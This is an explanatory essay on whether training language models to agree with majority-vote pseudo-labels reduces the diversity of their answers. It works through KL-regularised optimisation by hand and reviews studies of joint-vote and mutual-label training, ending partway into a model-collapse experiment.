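# Does training language models to agree with one another reduce the diversity of their answers?

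## What it means to train models to agree, and what counts as diversity

Consensus training is a way to improve a language model without an answer key. One model answers the same question many times, or several models answer it, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. Machine-learning researchers call this answer a pseudo-label. The model earns a reward whenever its answer matches the pseudo-label. The method appeals mainly because checked answers are expensive. He, Zuo and colleagues argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) that people also find it harder to supply reliable answers as models match or pass human experts in specialised fields.

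Rewarding models for agreement may make common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Some rare answers are mistakes, but a rare answer can also be the only good idea in the batch. If many models are trained this way, they may also become more alike, which could lead to monoculture, where many decisions depend on models that behave and fail in similar ways.

### How a model answers, and how training changes its answers

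A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To sample an answer, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so two runs on the same question can produce different text. Raising the temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, which makes runs vary more. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token, and every run produces the same text. Many chains of reasoning can end in the same final answer, so the probability of that answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it.

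Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Any later training is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sorts post-training into three methods. In the simplest, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good example answers token by token, just as it learned to predict ordinary text.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one judged better than the other, usually by a person or another model. Older methods first train a separate reward model to imitate those judgements. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip that step. Its method, DPO, measures how much each answer's probability has changed since training started, and trains the model to raise the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's. DPO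 depends only on this relative change, so both probabilities can fall, and Lambert notes that in practice they often do, the worse answer's by more. Some researchers suspect that the freed probability goes to answers that weren't in the comparisons.

The third method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024). A program checks each answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution, and gives a reward only if the answer passes. A common way to turn these rewards into updates is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average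 of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer therefore scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all four get the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Both preference training and reinforcement learning usually include a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues write that one purpose of this penalty is to preserve diversity, because without it a model can collapse onto a single high-reward answer. Researchers therefore knew about this risk well before anyone rewarded models specifically for agreeing.

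### Three forms of consensus training

In the simplest form, a single model is trained to agree with its own most common answer. The program samples many answers from the model and gives a reward of 1 to each that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. He and colleagues call this an ensemble-based reward, a category that assumes answers are more likely to be correct when samples agree on them. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this assumption. It compared the consistency of four models' answers with their accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Even with correlations that strong, a model can be consistently wrong on some questions, and training then rewards the wrong answer.

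In a more elaborate version, copies of one model debate before the vote. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, ran three copies for two rounds. Each copy answered alone, then read the others' reasoning and answered again. A majority vote on the final answers split the responses into those that supported the winning answer and those that dissented. Samanta and colleagues tried three ways of training on the result. They fine-tuned on the majority responses alone, used the majority answer as a GRPO reward, and used the majority and dissenting responses as the better and worse answers for DPO. "Consensus training" therefore describes where the label comes from, and almost any of the usual algorithms can use that label. Majority voting on independent samples from a single model is the special case with no discussion.

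Different models can also be trained to match a joint vote. Yuan and colleagues took four models of seven to nine billion parameters from different developers, drew sixteen answers from each, and pooled all sixty-four. They weighted each model's votes by the share of its samples that gave its most common answer. This weighting can change the result. For example, suppose three models give ten answers each. One answers 12 every time, so its ten votes have weight 1.0 and count for 10. The other two each answer 15 six times and scatter their remaining four votes, so 15 gets twelve votes at weight 0.6, or 7.2. A plain count would pick 15, but the weighted vote picks 12, and all three models are then trained towards 12.

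These arrangements could affect diversity differently. A model that trains on its own majority answer has no direct link to other models. Debating copies start from the same weights, so their agreement is still agreement within one model. Only the joint vote trains models with different origins towards the same target.

All three need answers that a program can extract and compare, though some variants group answers by meaning instead of exact match. He et al. point out that mathematics suits voting for this reason, and that many general tasks have no criterion for a vote. Consensus training is therefore mostly done on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and most of what is known about stories or advice comes from other kinds of training.

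### Two levels of diversity

Within-model diversity is how much one model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other, and between-model diversity is how much different models' answers to that prompt differ. Either kind can exist without the other. If one model always recommends Lisbon for a holiday and another always recommends Kyoto, neither has any within-model diversity, yet a person who asks both gets two ideas. If both models instead spread their answers evenly over the same ten cities, each gives varied answers, but the second suggests no cities that the first doesn't. Real models may have too little of both kinds. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Jiang and colleagues that found repetition within single models on open-ended prompts and even stronger similarity across models.

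At either level, researchers can compare final answers, such as the number at the end of a calculation, the reasoning that led to them, or whole open-ended texts. Results for one do not carry over to another. For example, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, remove the reasoning traces before measuring diversity, so their figures describe the responses a user would see but don't show whether the model reached them through one line of reasoning or several.

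*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) uses the question of how many divisors 196 has. One can find the answer, 9, by factorising 196 into 2² × 7² and multiplying (2 + 1) by (2 + 1), or by listing the pairs 1 × 196, 2 × 98, 4 × 49, 7 × 28 and 14 × 14. Anyone who lists the pairs and counts 14 twice gets 10. Suppose that, out of ten samples, seven give 9, two give 10 and one gives 8. Training that moves all ten to 9 reduces the variety of final answers without losing anything useful. It could still do harm if it also eliminated the factorising method, because a second method helps catch mistakes such as counting 14 twice. If most samples had made that mistake, the same training would have made it more common.

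A request for a short story about a lost key has no single correct plot, so ten samples might have ten different ones. If training draws them all towards the most common plot, such as a key that opens a dead grandfather's desk, each story may still be good, perhaps better written than before. But someone who asks five times in search of an idea will get the same idea each time. Jain and colleagues argue that people expect stories to vary in plot, genre and setting, and that different vocabulary does not make up for a repeated plot.

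Many requests lie in between. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has about twenty right answers, and a model that always replies "Mexico" is never wrong. Training models to agree on "Mexico" would remove the other correct answers without correcting any errors.

### Measuring it

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It can differ widely between two models that are each right 20% of the time. If one model has an independent 20% chance of being right on every attempt at every problem, its pass@16 is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. If the other always solves the same 20% of problems and never solves the rest, its pass@16 is 20%. Because pass@k reflects this difference and average accuracy does not, a fall in pass@k while accuracy rises is a common warning sign of lost variety.

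Self-consistency is the share of a model's sampled answers that equal its most common answer. In the divisor example it is 0.7. It would also be 0.7 if the seven matching answers had all been 10, because the measure doesn't depend on correctness. It does depend on temperature. At temperature zero, self-consistency is trivially 1, so comparisons before and after training need to use the same temperature.

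Neither measure suits stories, because no two match exactly. Researchers instead use an embedding model to turn each story into a list of numbers, so that stories with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists is near 0 if the stories mean the same thing and near 1 if they are unrelated. The mean embedding distance is the average over all pairs. If two of three stories are near-copies and the third is unrelated, the pairwise distances are about 0, 1 and 1, and the mean is about 0.67.

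The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in *The Vendi Score* (2022), uses the same similarities to express a set's diversity as the number of completely different outputs that would be equally diverse. It ranges from 1, when all n outputs are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities divided by n, and sum to 1. For the three stories the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which gives a score of 1.89. This is slightly under 2 because the set contains two kinds of story in unequal numbers.

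Mean distance and the Vendi score both depend heavily on the task. For Olmo 3, an open model, Karouzos and colleagues report a mean distance before any post-training of 0.54 on creative-writing prompts and 0.17 on grade-school word problems. The sixteen stories per prompt had a Vendi score of 6.9. A low score on word problems is therefore not worrying in itself; the change from a comparable starting point matters more. Because the two measures usually use the same embeddings, a fall in both is not two separate pieces of evidence.

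Embeddings can also miss differences that people care about. Jain and colleagues had volunteers mark whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different. Embedding distance correlated with the majority judgment at 0.79 for creative writing, but only at 0.43 for questions with a single right answer. The study was small (22 annotators and 105 pairs), so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, for factual questions, comparing the answers themselves seems safer.

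Error correlation is how strongly two models, or two samples of one model, tend to be wrong on the same questions. If two models each miss 20 questions out of 100 and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss about 4 of the same questions. If they both miss 12, the correlation is 0.5, and if they miss the same 20, it is 1. For a vote, it also matters whether they give the *same* wrong answer, because wrong answers that differ from one another rarely win. The main theoretical reason to expect a joint vote to beat a model's own majority is that different models' errors should be less correlated than one model's repeated samples. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports such an advantage on mathematics and explains that resampling one model repeats its systematic errors, while a panel with different weaknesses does not share them. The paper has only one training run for each kind of reward,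 so the ranking is better evidence than the size of the gaps.

### What to ask of each experiment

Rewarding models for agreement will probably increase agreement, but doesn't guarantee it. Since a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show that agreement rose, the test is to compare self-consistency before and after training, at the same temperature.

Training can reduce diversity by removing wrong answers or by narrowing the range of correct ones. Where answers can be checked, Karouzos and colleagues distinguish the two by measuring diversity over all sixteen outputs and then over only the correct ones. If diversity falls in the full set but holds steady among the correct outputs, training has mostly removed mistakes. If it falls among the correct outputs, the range of correct answers has narrowed. Stories can't be sorted into correct and incorrect, so someone has to judge whether anything of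 value was lost.

Higher self-consistency in every model does not show whether different models have become more alike, because one model may settle on the answer that 196 has 9 divisors while another settles on 10. Testing this requires giving several models the same prompts before and after training and comparing answers across models. Neither Karouzos and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues set out to do that. Jain and colleagues suggest that restoring variety within models may also restore some between them, which is plausible, but the holiday example shows that it does not necessarily follow.

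## How a reward for agreement concentrates answers: a worked example

We can calculate by hand how a joint vote changes the answers of several models. The calculation combines a reward of 1 or 0 for matching the pseudo-label with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It assumes perfect training with unlimited samples, continued until no further improvement is possible. Real training stops earlier, so the calculation shows which way the answers shift and the limit of that shift, but it doesn't predict the results for any particular model.

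### From the reward to the new probabilities

The usual penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the divergence is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the trained model's answers. The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the model from its starting point.

Say the starting model gives the pseudo-label with probability p and the trained model gives it with probability q. The average reward is then simply q. Shifting probability from one unrewarded answer to another earns nothing and adds to the penalty, so the best policy scales all the other answers down by the same factor. That leaves only q to choose, and training maximises

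q − β [ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

Training multiplies the odds of the label by e^(1/β). This is the same as multiplying the label's probability by e^(1/β), leaving the other probabilities unchanged, and then dividing them all by the new total. The formula comes from He and colleagues, who derive it for a model that trains on its own majority answer. It also holds for a joint vote as long as each model has its own penalty, as in the weighted-vote method of Yuan and colleagues. The models then share a label, but each has its own version of the optimization problem.

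With β = 0.5 the factor is e², or about 7.4. A label that starts at probability 0.2 has odds of 0.25. Training raises the odds to 1.85, which is a probability of 0.65. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the same label ends up at 0.9998.

### Three models and one question

Suppose three models answer a question with three possible answers, A, B and C. Their starting probabilities add up to 1.3 votes for A, 1.2 for B and 0.5 for C, so a plain vote picks A. The table shows the probabilities of A, B and C, in that order, before and after training with β = 0.5. The last column shows the result if the label is B instead of A.

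| | Start | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.92, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.21, 0.76, 0.03 |
| Model 2 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.88, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.65, 0.13 |
| Model 3 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.31, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.95, 0.02 |
| Mean pairwise agreement | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two models, answering once each, give the same answer. For Models 1 and 2, it starts at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.39. Average agreement across the three pairs doubles when the models train towards A.

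Unlike the others, Model 3 preferred B, and training on A shifts its answers toward A. Its self-consistency falls slightly, from 0.70 to 0.65, because it now splits its answers between A and B. So a model in the minority can become a little more varied for a while even as it becomes more like the others.

If each model instead trains on its own most common answer, Models 1 and 2 move towards A and Model 3 moves towards B. All three become much more self-consistent (0.92, 0.88 and 0.95), but mean pairwise agreement stays at 0.33 because Models 1 and 2 become more alike while Model 3 moves away from both. At least in this example, the whole group converges only when the models train on a shared label.

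Yuan and colleagues' self-consistency weighting gives the three models' votes weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. A then gets 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.14 = 0.75, and B gets 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.49 = 0.77. B becomes the label for all three models, even though only the third and most confident model favors it.

Chance can also decide a narrow result like this, because real votes use samples rather than exact probabilities. If each model votes with sixteen sampled answers, B gets more plain votes than A a little over a third of the time. Once the models have trained fully on A, A leads by about 2.4 to 0.4 and B has almost no chance in the next vote. In actual training, the models take a small step after each vote, so the label could change a few times before one answer has a clear lead.

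The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true, so agreement rises by the same amount either way. If A is true, training on A raises the models' average accuracy from 43% to 82%, but if B is true, it lowers average accuracy from 40% to 14%. Researchers have measured this kind of convergence on wrong answers in real models.

### Losing answers and losing reasoning paths

The reward does not distinguish between reasoning paths that end in the same answer. Suppose Model 1's 0.6 for answer A is split between two reasoning paths, one with probability 0.4 and the other with 0.2. Training on A multiplies both probabilities by 7.4 and divides them by the same total, which gives 0.61 and 0.31. The first path is still twice as likely as the second.

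*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that two outputs with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio at the optimum, whatever the penalty strength β. An answer-level reward therefore removes competing answers but, at the optimum, does not favour one path to the label over another. A rare path stays as rare relative to the common one as it was before.

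Whole methods can still become more or less common if they lead to the label at different rates. On the divisors of 196, suppose a model factorises half the time, getting 9 in 98% of those attempts, and lists pairs the other half, getting 9 in 80%. With label 9 and a small β, the optimum keeps nearly all the attempts that reached 9 and almost none of the others, so factorising ends up with 55% of the total and listing with 45%. But suppose every failed attempt gave 10 and the vote somehow picked 10. Factorising reached 10 in only 2% of attempts and listing in 20%, so factorising would fall to about 9% despite being the more accurate method, and the right answer would almost disappear.

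### How training loses paths anyway

Models do lose reasoning variety in practice, so some assumption behind the exact result must fail. One assumption is unlimited sampling. A path with probability 0.05 has a 66% chance of not appearing in eight samples, and a path that isn't sampled earns no reward. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this selection bias in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, and prove that correct paths which start out likelier are more likely to gain from training. In the exact solution for a fixed batch of samples, the ratio of a sampled path's probability to a missed path's probability grows by the full factor e^(1/β). Gai and colleagues also describe a "reinforcement bias", in which likelier paths gain more probability in absolute terms. This happens in the exact solution too (0.4 gains more than 0.2), but on its own it leaves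 the ratio between paths unchanged, so the loss of variety comes from the paths that sampling missed.

Repeated rounds can make such accidents permanent. A penalty that always refers to the original model keeps pulling the mix of paths back towards its original proportions. Some training programs instead use each round's result as the reference for the next. The effect on answers then compounds, and Model 3's probability of A rises from 0.20 to 0.65, then 0.93, then 0.99. He and colleagues prove that a model training on its own majority answer converges on that answer completely, provided that the majority answer never changes and every update raises its probability. In their result, the paths to that answer still keep their original proportions. A moving reference therefore lets sampling accidents accumulate uncorrected, but does not by itself favour any path.

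More rounds also mean more updates on questions the model can already solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model with an answer key and tested it on two hard benchmarks. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Their reward was for correct answers, but a reward for agreement also keeps updating the model after it has settled on the label, as long as an occasional sample differs.

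A weak or absent penalty removes the restraint. With no penalty, every way of dividing probability among the rewarded paths scores equally well, including putting it all on one path. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that chance events in training then determine the outcome. A more likely path appears in more samples, receives more updates and so becomes even more likely. A path has little chance of recovering once its probability is well below one over the number of samples. At a probability of 0.01, it has only an 8% chance of appearing among eight samples. Lochab and colleagues tested this in a toy environment with three correct outputs and no penalty, where they could track every probability exactly. The output that started with the highest probability took over, and when all three started equal, an arbitrary one did.

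Sampling errors aren't even necessary. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed training with exact gradients, in a simplified model that has one adjustable number for each outcome. For two outcomes i and j with probabilities p, they found

rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where a is the outcome's reward minus the average reward. If both outcomes earn the same, the likelier one still pulls ahead, because its probability multiplies its update. Take the two paths at 0.4 and 0.2 again, with the remaining 0.4 on unrewarded answers. Following this equation until the label has 99% of the probability turns the ratio of 2 to 1 into about 8 to 1. The drift slows as unrewarded answers disappear, since the rewarded ones are then no better than average, but it doesn't reverse. A language model's paths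 share the same weights, so the exact rate won't carry over. Sinha and colleagues describe a KL penalty as a force that opposes this drift and needs careful tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning on the majority's full responses raises the probability of their reasoning as well as their final answer. If the training set contained every response that reached the label, in its natural proportions, the mix of reasoning paths to that label would stay the same. A real training set contains only a few responses per question, and a developer who keeps just the shortest or best-written one teaches the model a single path. Training on another model's responses can also make the two models reason alike, which sharing a label does not require.

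The example so far treats each question separately, but the same weights answer every question. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's answers to questions it has solved become less varied, its answers to unsolved questions do too. Rewarding agreement on easy questions could therefore reduce variety on hard ones, where variety is most useful.

### Does the penalty itself favour a single answer?

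A common explanation for lost diversity is the direction of the KL penalty. The standard version, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's own answers, so it adds little penalty for answers the model has stopped giving. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, so it penalises dropping any of them. Lambert gives the textbook account, in which reverse KL is "mode-seeking" and the trained model can settle on one cluster of good answers and neglect the rest.

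GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition does not transfer well to language models. It comes from cases where the trained distribution has a restricted shape. A single bell curve, for example, can fit only one of two separate peaks, but a language model is flexible enough to represent both. With either direction of KL, equally rewarded answers keep their original ratio at the optimum. When the optimum is narrow, the cause is usually a small β or a starting model that already heavily favours one answer. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two initially equal answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

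This also explains why a formal guarantee against collapse may mean little in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under a KL penalty, every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with noisy rewards, finds that the penalty replaces complete collapse with a stable point strictly between 0 and 1. Both results are consistent with the formula for q. But at β = 0.05, Model 3's combined probability for B and C after training on A would be less than one in a hundred million, so those answers would almost never appear.

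In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that their models produced one style of solution under reverse KL and several under forward KL. But besides changing the direction, their forward-KL method rehearses stored answers from the starting model on questions that model already handled well, and drops the penalty on harder ones. The rehearsal may account for much of the benefit.

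An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that actual training can end far from the optimum. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with the model producing only one of the numbers. In most, that number was 1, which the starting model was already more likely to output. The optimum would have kept both numbers in their original ratio, so it cannot explain any run that ended on 2. Those runs suggest the sampling and feedback effects that Lochab and colleagues describe.

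*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) makes the strongest claim about reasoning paths. It defines a strategy as a set of paths whose probabilities rise and fall together during training. It proves that, under certain conditions on step size and path length, GRPO and two of its variants concentrate almost all probability on one strategy. It also proves that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent this if the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best's by enough relative to the penalty's coefficient, β.

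The second theorem seems to conflict with the divisor example, where both methods survived. The results differ because Huang and colleagues assign one reward to each strategy as a whole. If factorising earned 0.98 and listing 0.80, then at β = 0.05 factorising would become about 37 times as likely as listing, not 1.2 times. Which figure is closer depends on whether training can reinforce a method's successful attempts without also reinforcing its failed ones. Huang and colleagues offer some evidence that it can't fully separate them. Among correct solutions to competition problems, an update on one trace tended to raise the probability of other traces that used the same method, but barely changed or lowered the probability of traces that used a different one. If that is typical, even small differences in how often methods reach the label could eliminate most of a model's alternative methods.

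Changing the reward can counter some of this. GX-Chen and colleagues added a bonus for good answers that the starting model rarely gave, and many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. For training without an answer key, *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) combines the majority vote with a reward for novel reasoning. According to its theoretical analysis, rewarding correctness alone does not select for varied reasoning paths, but adding a small reward for variation does.

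## Different models trained on a joint vote or on one another's output

In the worked example, the three models converged only when they all trained on a shared label. Yuan and colleagues trained real models this way. The stated goal of their method, Reinforcement Learning from Coevolutionary Collective Feedback (RLCCF), is to maximise "collective consistency", meaning agreement among the whole group's answers. Theirs is the most direct experiment on training different models to agree, although they mainly wanted better accuracy and measured little else.

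### Four models and one label

The four models, each from a different developer, were LLaMA-3.1-8B, InternLM3-8B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained on 700 competition mathematics problems without the answers, 100 from each of seven subject areas. The weighted vote over all 64 answers to each problem produced one shared pseudo-label, but each model updated only on its own 16 answers. The models therefore influenced each other only through the pseudo-label.

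For comparison, Yuan and colleagues also trained each model alone on its own majority vote. They took each vote over 64 of the model's answers and again used 16 for the update, so both methods had the same number of votes and updates. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks. The last row gives the accuracy of a vote among all four models.

| | Before training | Trained on own votes | Trained on joint vote |
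|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.92 | 40.31 | 40.60 |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.99 | 36.96 | 38.48 |
| InternLM3-8B | 34.51 | 39.65 | 39.80 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 23.68 | 24.00 | 25.51 |
| Vote of all four | 48.70 | 48.06 | 50.90 |

All four models improved, but for three of them, training on their own votes produced most of the improvement. The joint vote added about 1.5 points for GLM and LLaMA and 0.3 or less for the other two. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the training with a plain count of votes instead of a weighted one, Qwen and InternLM did slightly worse than they had on their own votes, and the joint vote's average advantage across the four models fell to 0.2 points.

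The group vote is weaker evidence for joint training than it looks. It rose by 2.2 points after joint training and fell after separate training, but the fall comes from three problems. The average gives all four benchmarks equal weight, although AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the AMC set has 83. After separate training, the vote lost one problem on AIME and two on AMC, and it gained on both of the larger benchmarks. If every problem had counted equally, separate training would have improved the vote too. Yuan and colleagues also write that existing single-model methods had not raised the group vote, but in their own results EMPO, which trains a model to make its own answers less varied, raised it to 49.09.

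RLCCF's own gain is better supported. The vote's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 47.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of several hundred olympiad problems, where the separately trained models reached 45.4%. On AIME, the hardest of the four benchmarks, it stayed at 20%, or six problems out of 30, although each individual model improved (InternLM, for example, went from 8.1% to 13.2%). One would expect this result if the models mostly learned to give the answers that the group could already find by voting more often, but 30 problems are too few to be sure.

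### Did the four models become more alike?

Yuan and colleagues show the distribution of each model's answers to one problem, whose correct answer is 1. Both kinds of training concentrated each model's answers. When the models had trained each on its own votes, they peaked at different answers, and their joint vote was wrong. After RLCCF, the four peaks moved closer together and the vote was right. This is the same contrast as in the worked example, where separate training made each model more certain without making the group agree.

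However, this is a single example, which Yuan and colleagues chose as representative. It shows that convergence can remove an error, but not how often it does so, or how often the four peaks moved to the same wrong answer. Surprisingly, given the method's goal, the paper doesn't report collective consistency over a whole benchmark. Yuan and colleagues sampled 32 answers from each model to every test problem, enough to calculate how often two models agree, how often they agree on a wrong answer, and pass@k, all before and after training, but they report none of these. They also tested no open-ended tasks, so their results provide no evidence about stories or advice.

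The published averages allow a rough check. Before training, the average model scored 30.8% and the vote 48.7%, a lead of 17.9 points. After RLCCF the lead was 14.8 points, because the average model had gained 5.3 points and the vote only 2.2. A vote can only beat its average member if the answers vary, so the smaller lead suggests that some variety disappeared, but not which kind. Separate training shrank the lead even more, to 12.8 points, perhaps because each model became more consistent but on a different answer, which split the vote. So a smaller lead doesn't show that the models have become more like each other.

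### Are the models' errors independent?

Yuan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a joint vote to find the correct answer. They represent each answer as a point and assume that each model's answers scatter around a point that differs from the correct one by the model's own bias. If the biases are independent and average zero, they cancel out as the number of models grows, and the mean of all answers approaches the correct point. Yuan and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because their models have different developers, architectures and training data.

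The argument needs both parts of the assumption. If all the models have absorbed the same misconception, the average bias isn't zero, and adding models just gives a more precise estimate of the misconception. Partial correlation does damage too. When each bias has standard deviation s and each pair has correlation ρ, the average over N models has variance

s² [ 1/N + (1 − 1/N) ρ ].

When four models make independent errors, the typical error of their average is half that of one model. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.4, it is 74% of one model's, and adding more models cannot bring it below 63%.

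A bigger problem is that RLCCF takes a vote on the models' answers rather than averaging them. If two models answer 9 and two answer 11, the average is 10, but 10 gets no votes. The vote can still be right when models fail on the same problems, as long as their wrong answers are scattered.

Later measurements on two of the four models suggest that the models' errors are not independent but that this weaker condition often holds. In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each answered 500 competition problems once, before any consensus training. Both were wrong on 28.6% of the problems. The paper's other figures imply that independent models with the same accuracies would both have been wrong on about 18%. But the two models gave the same wrong answer on only 1.8% of problems, while two samples from Qwen gave the same wrong answer 5.2% of the time. So asking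 a different model rather than resampling the same one has an advantage, at least for problems with many possible wrong answers.

Models' errors may be less independent on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that choosing models from different families does not consistently diversify the errors of AI judges. Even if the models' errors are independent at the start, each RLCCF update pushes all four models towards the same label, so their errors become correlated if that label is wrong.

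Models can also help each other when their errors are not independent, if they are good at different things. In a second experiment, Yuan and colleagues paired a Qwen model specialised in mathematics with one specialised in code, and used 100 problems of each kind. Each model alone struggled outside its speciality, but the pair improved steadily on the mixture. Agreement probably removed errors here because, on most questions, one model had good reason to be more confident than the other.

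### Two models that supply each other's labels

Yang and colleagues then trained different models together and, unlike Yuan and colleagues, tracked how much the models agreed. In their method, Co-RL, two models each write twelve answers to a problem, and an answer earns a reward if it matches the other model's most common answer, rather than the winner of a pooled vote. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, on competition mathematics.

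Different models can train on each other's votes for a while and remain clearly distinct. At the end of training, models from different families had the same majority answer on 68.4% of problems on average, compared with 79.8% for two copies of the same model. Agreement was only 60.4% when Yang and colleagues used different families and also gave one of the models a reworded version of each problem.

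It's harder to tell how much more alike the models became. Yang and colleagues compare these figures with 100% for a model that trains on its own vote, but that is 100% by definition, since there is only one vote. A better comparison would be the agreement between Qwen and Llama after each had trained alone. The measurements before training imply that single answers from the two pairs matched on about 34% and 44% of problems. Both figures are well below 68.4%, but majority answers usually agree more often than single ones, so training accounts for an unknown part of the difference. Some of the extra agreement must come from both models getting better at mathematics, but Yang and colleagues don't separate agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones at the end of training.

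Joint training did help the vote. Yang and colleagues compared it with separate training of the same two models, using eight answers for every vote. Over three mathematics benchmarks, the smaller pair's joint vote scored 66.9% after Co-RL and 64.9% after separate training, and the larger pair's scored 72.3% and 69.7%. This is some independent support for the improvement that Yuan and colleagues found. (For the larger pair, though, eight answers from Qwen alone did slightly better than the mixed vote, at 73.0%.)

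Across twelve runs, the models that agreed less at the end also gained more over self-training, with a correlation of 0.88. Yang and colleagues conclude that diversity improves performance. They may well be right, but the correlation alone can't show that disagreement caused the gains, because the runs with less agreement also differed in other ways, such as which model supplied the labels and how the problems were worded.

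Their theory, meanwhile, predicts that disagreement eventually disappears. Consider one question, and let p_A and p_B be the two models' probabilities of answering it correctly. Yang and colleagues treat all wrong answers as a single answer and leave out the KL penalty. A model that trains on its own votes then ends up always right if it starts above ½ and always wrong if it starts below. When two models supply each other's labels, what matters is the sum:

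- if p_A + p_B > 1, both models end up always right;
- if p_A + p_B < 1, both end up always wrong.

Yang and colleagues emphasise the first case, in which models that start at 0.9 and 0.2 both learn the right answer, although the second would have settled on a wrong one by itself. But the reverse can happen just as easily. If the models start at 0.7 and 0.2, joint training makes both of them wrong, even though the first would have become reliably right alone.

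Suppose that every pair of starting probabilities is equally likely. Separate training then leaves both models right on a quarter of questions, both wrong on a quarter, and split on the remaining half. Joint training leaves both right on half and both wrong on half. Average accuracy is 50% either way, but joint training turns every split into a shared success or a shared failure. In this theory, joint training therefore improves accuracy only if it tends to settle splits on the right answer. This is plausible for problems that at least one of the models handles well, but much less so for trick questions. The theory is also too pessimistic because it treats all wrong answers as one, when in practice they often divide the vote.

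### Training on a pool of everyone's text

Models can also learn from one another without a vote or a reward, by training on text the others have written. This happens by accident when developers collect AI-written text from the internet for training. A model trained repeatedly on its own output tends to get worse and produce more uniform text, which researchers call model collapse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether having several models slows this collapse.

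Hodel and West started from identical copies of a small language model and divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. After training on its share, each model wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages. Hodel and West then pooled and shuffled all the continuations, divided them equally among the models and trained each model on its new share. They did this for ten rounds, separately with OPT-125M and GPT-2, which have about 125 million parameters each. After each round, they measured perplexity, or how badly the models predicted real Wikipedia text that they hadn't trained on.

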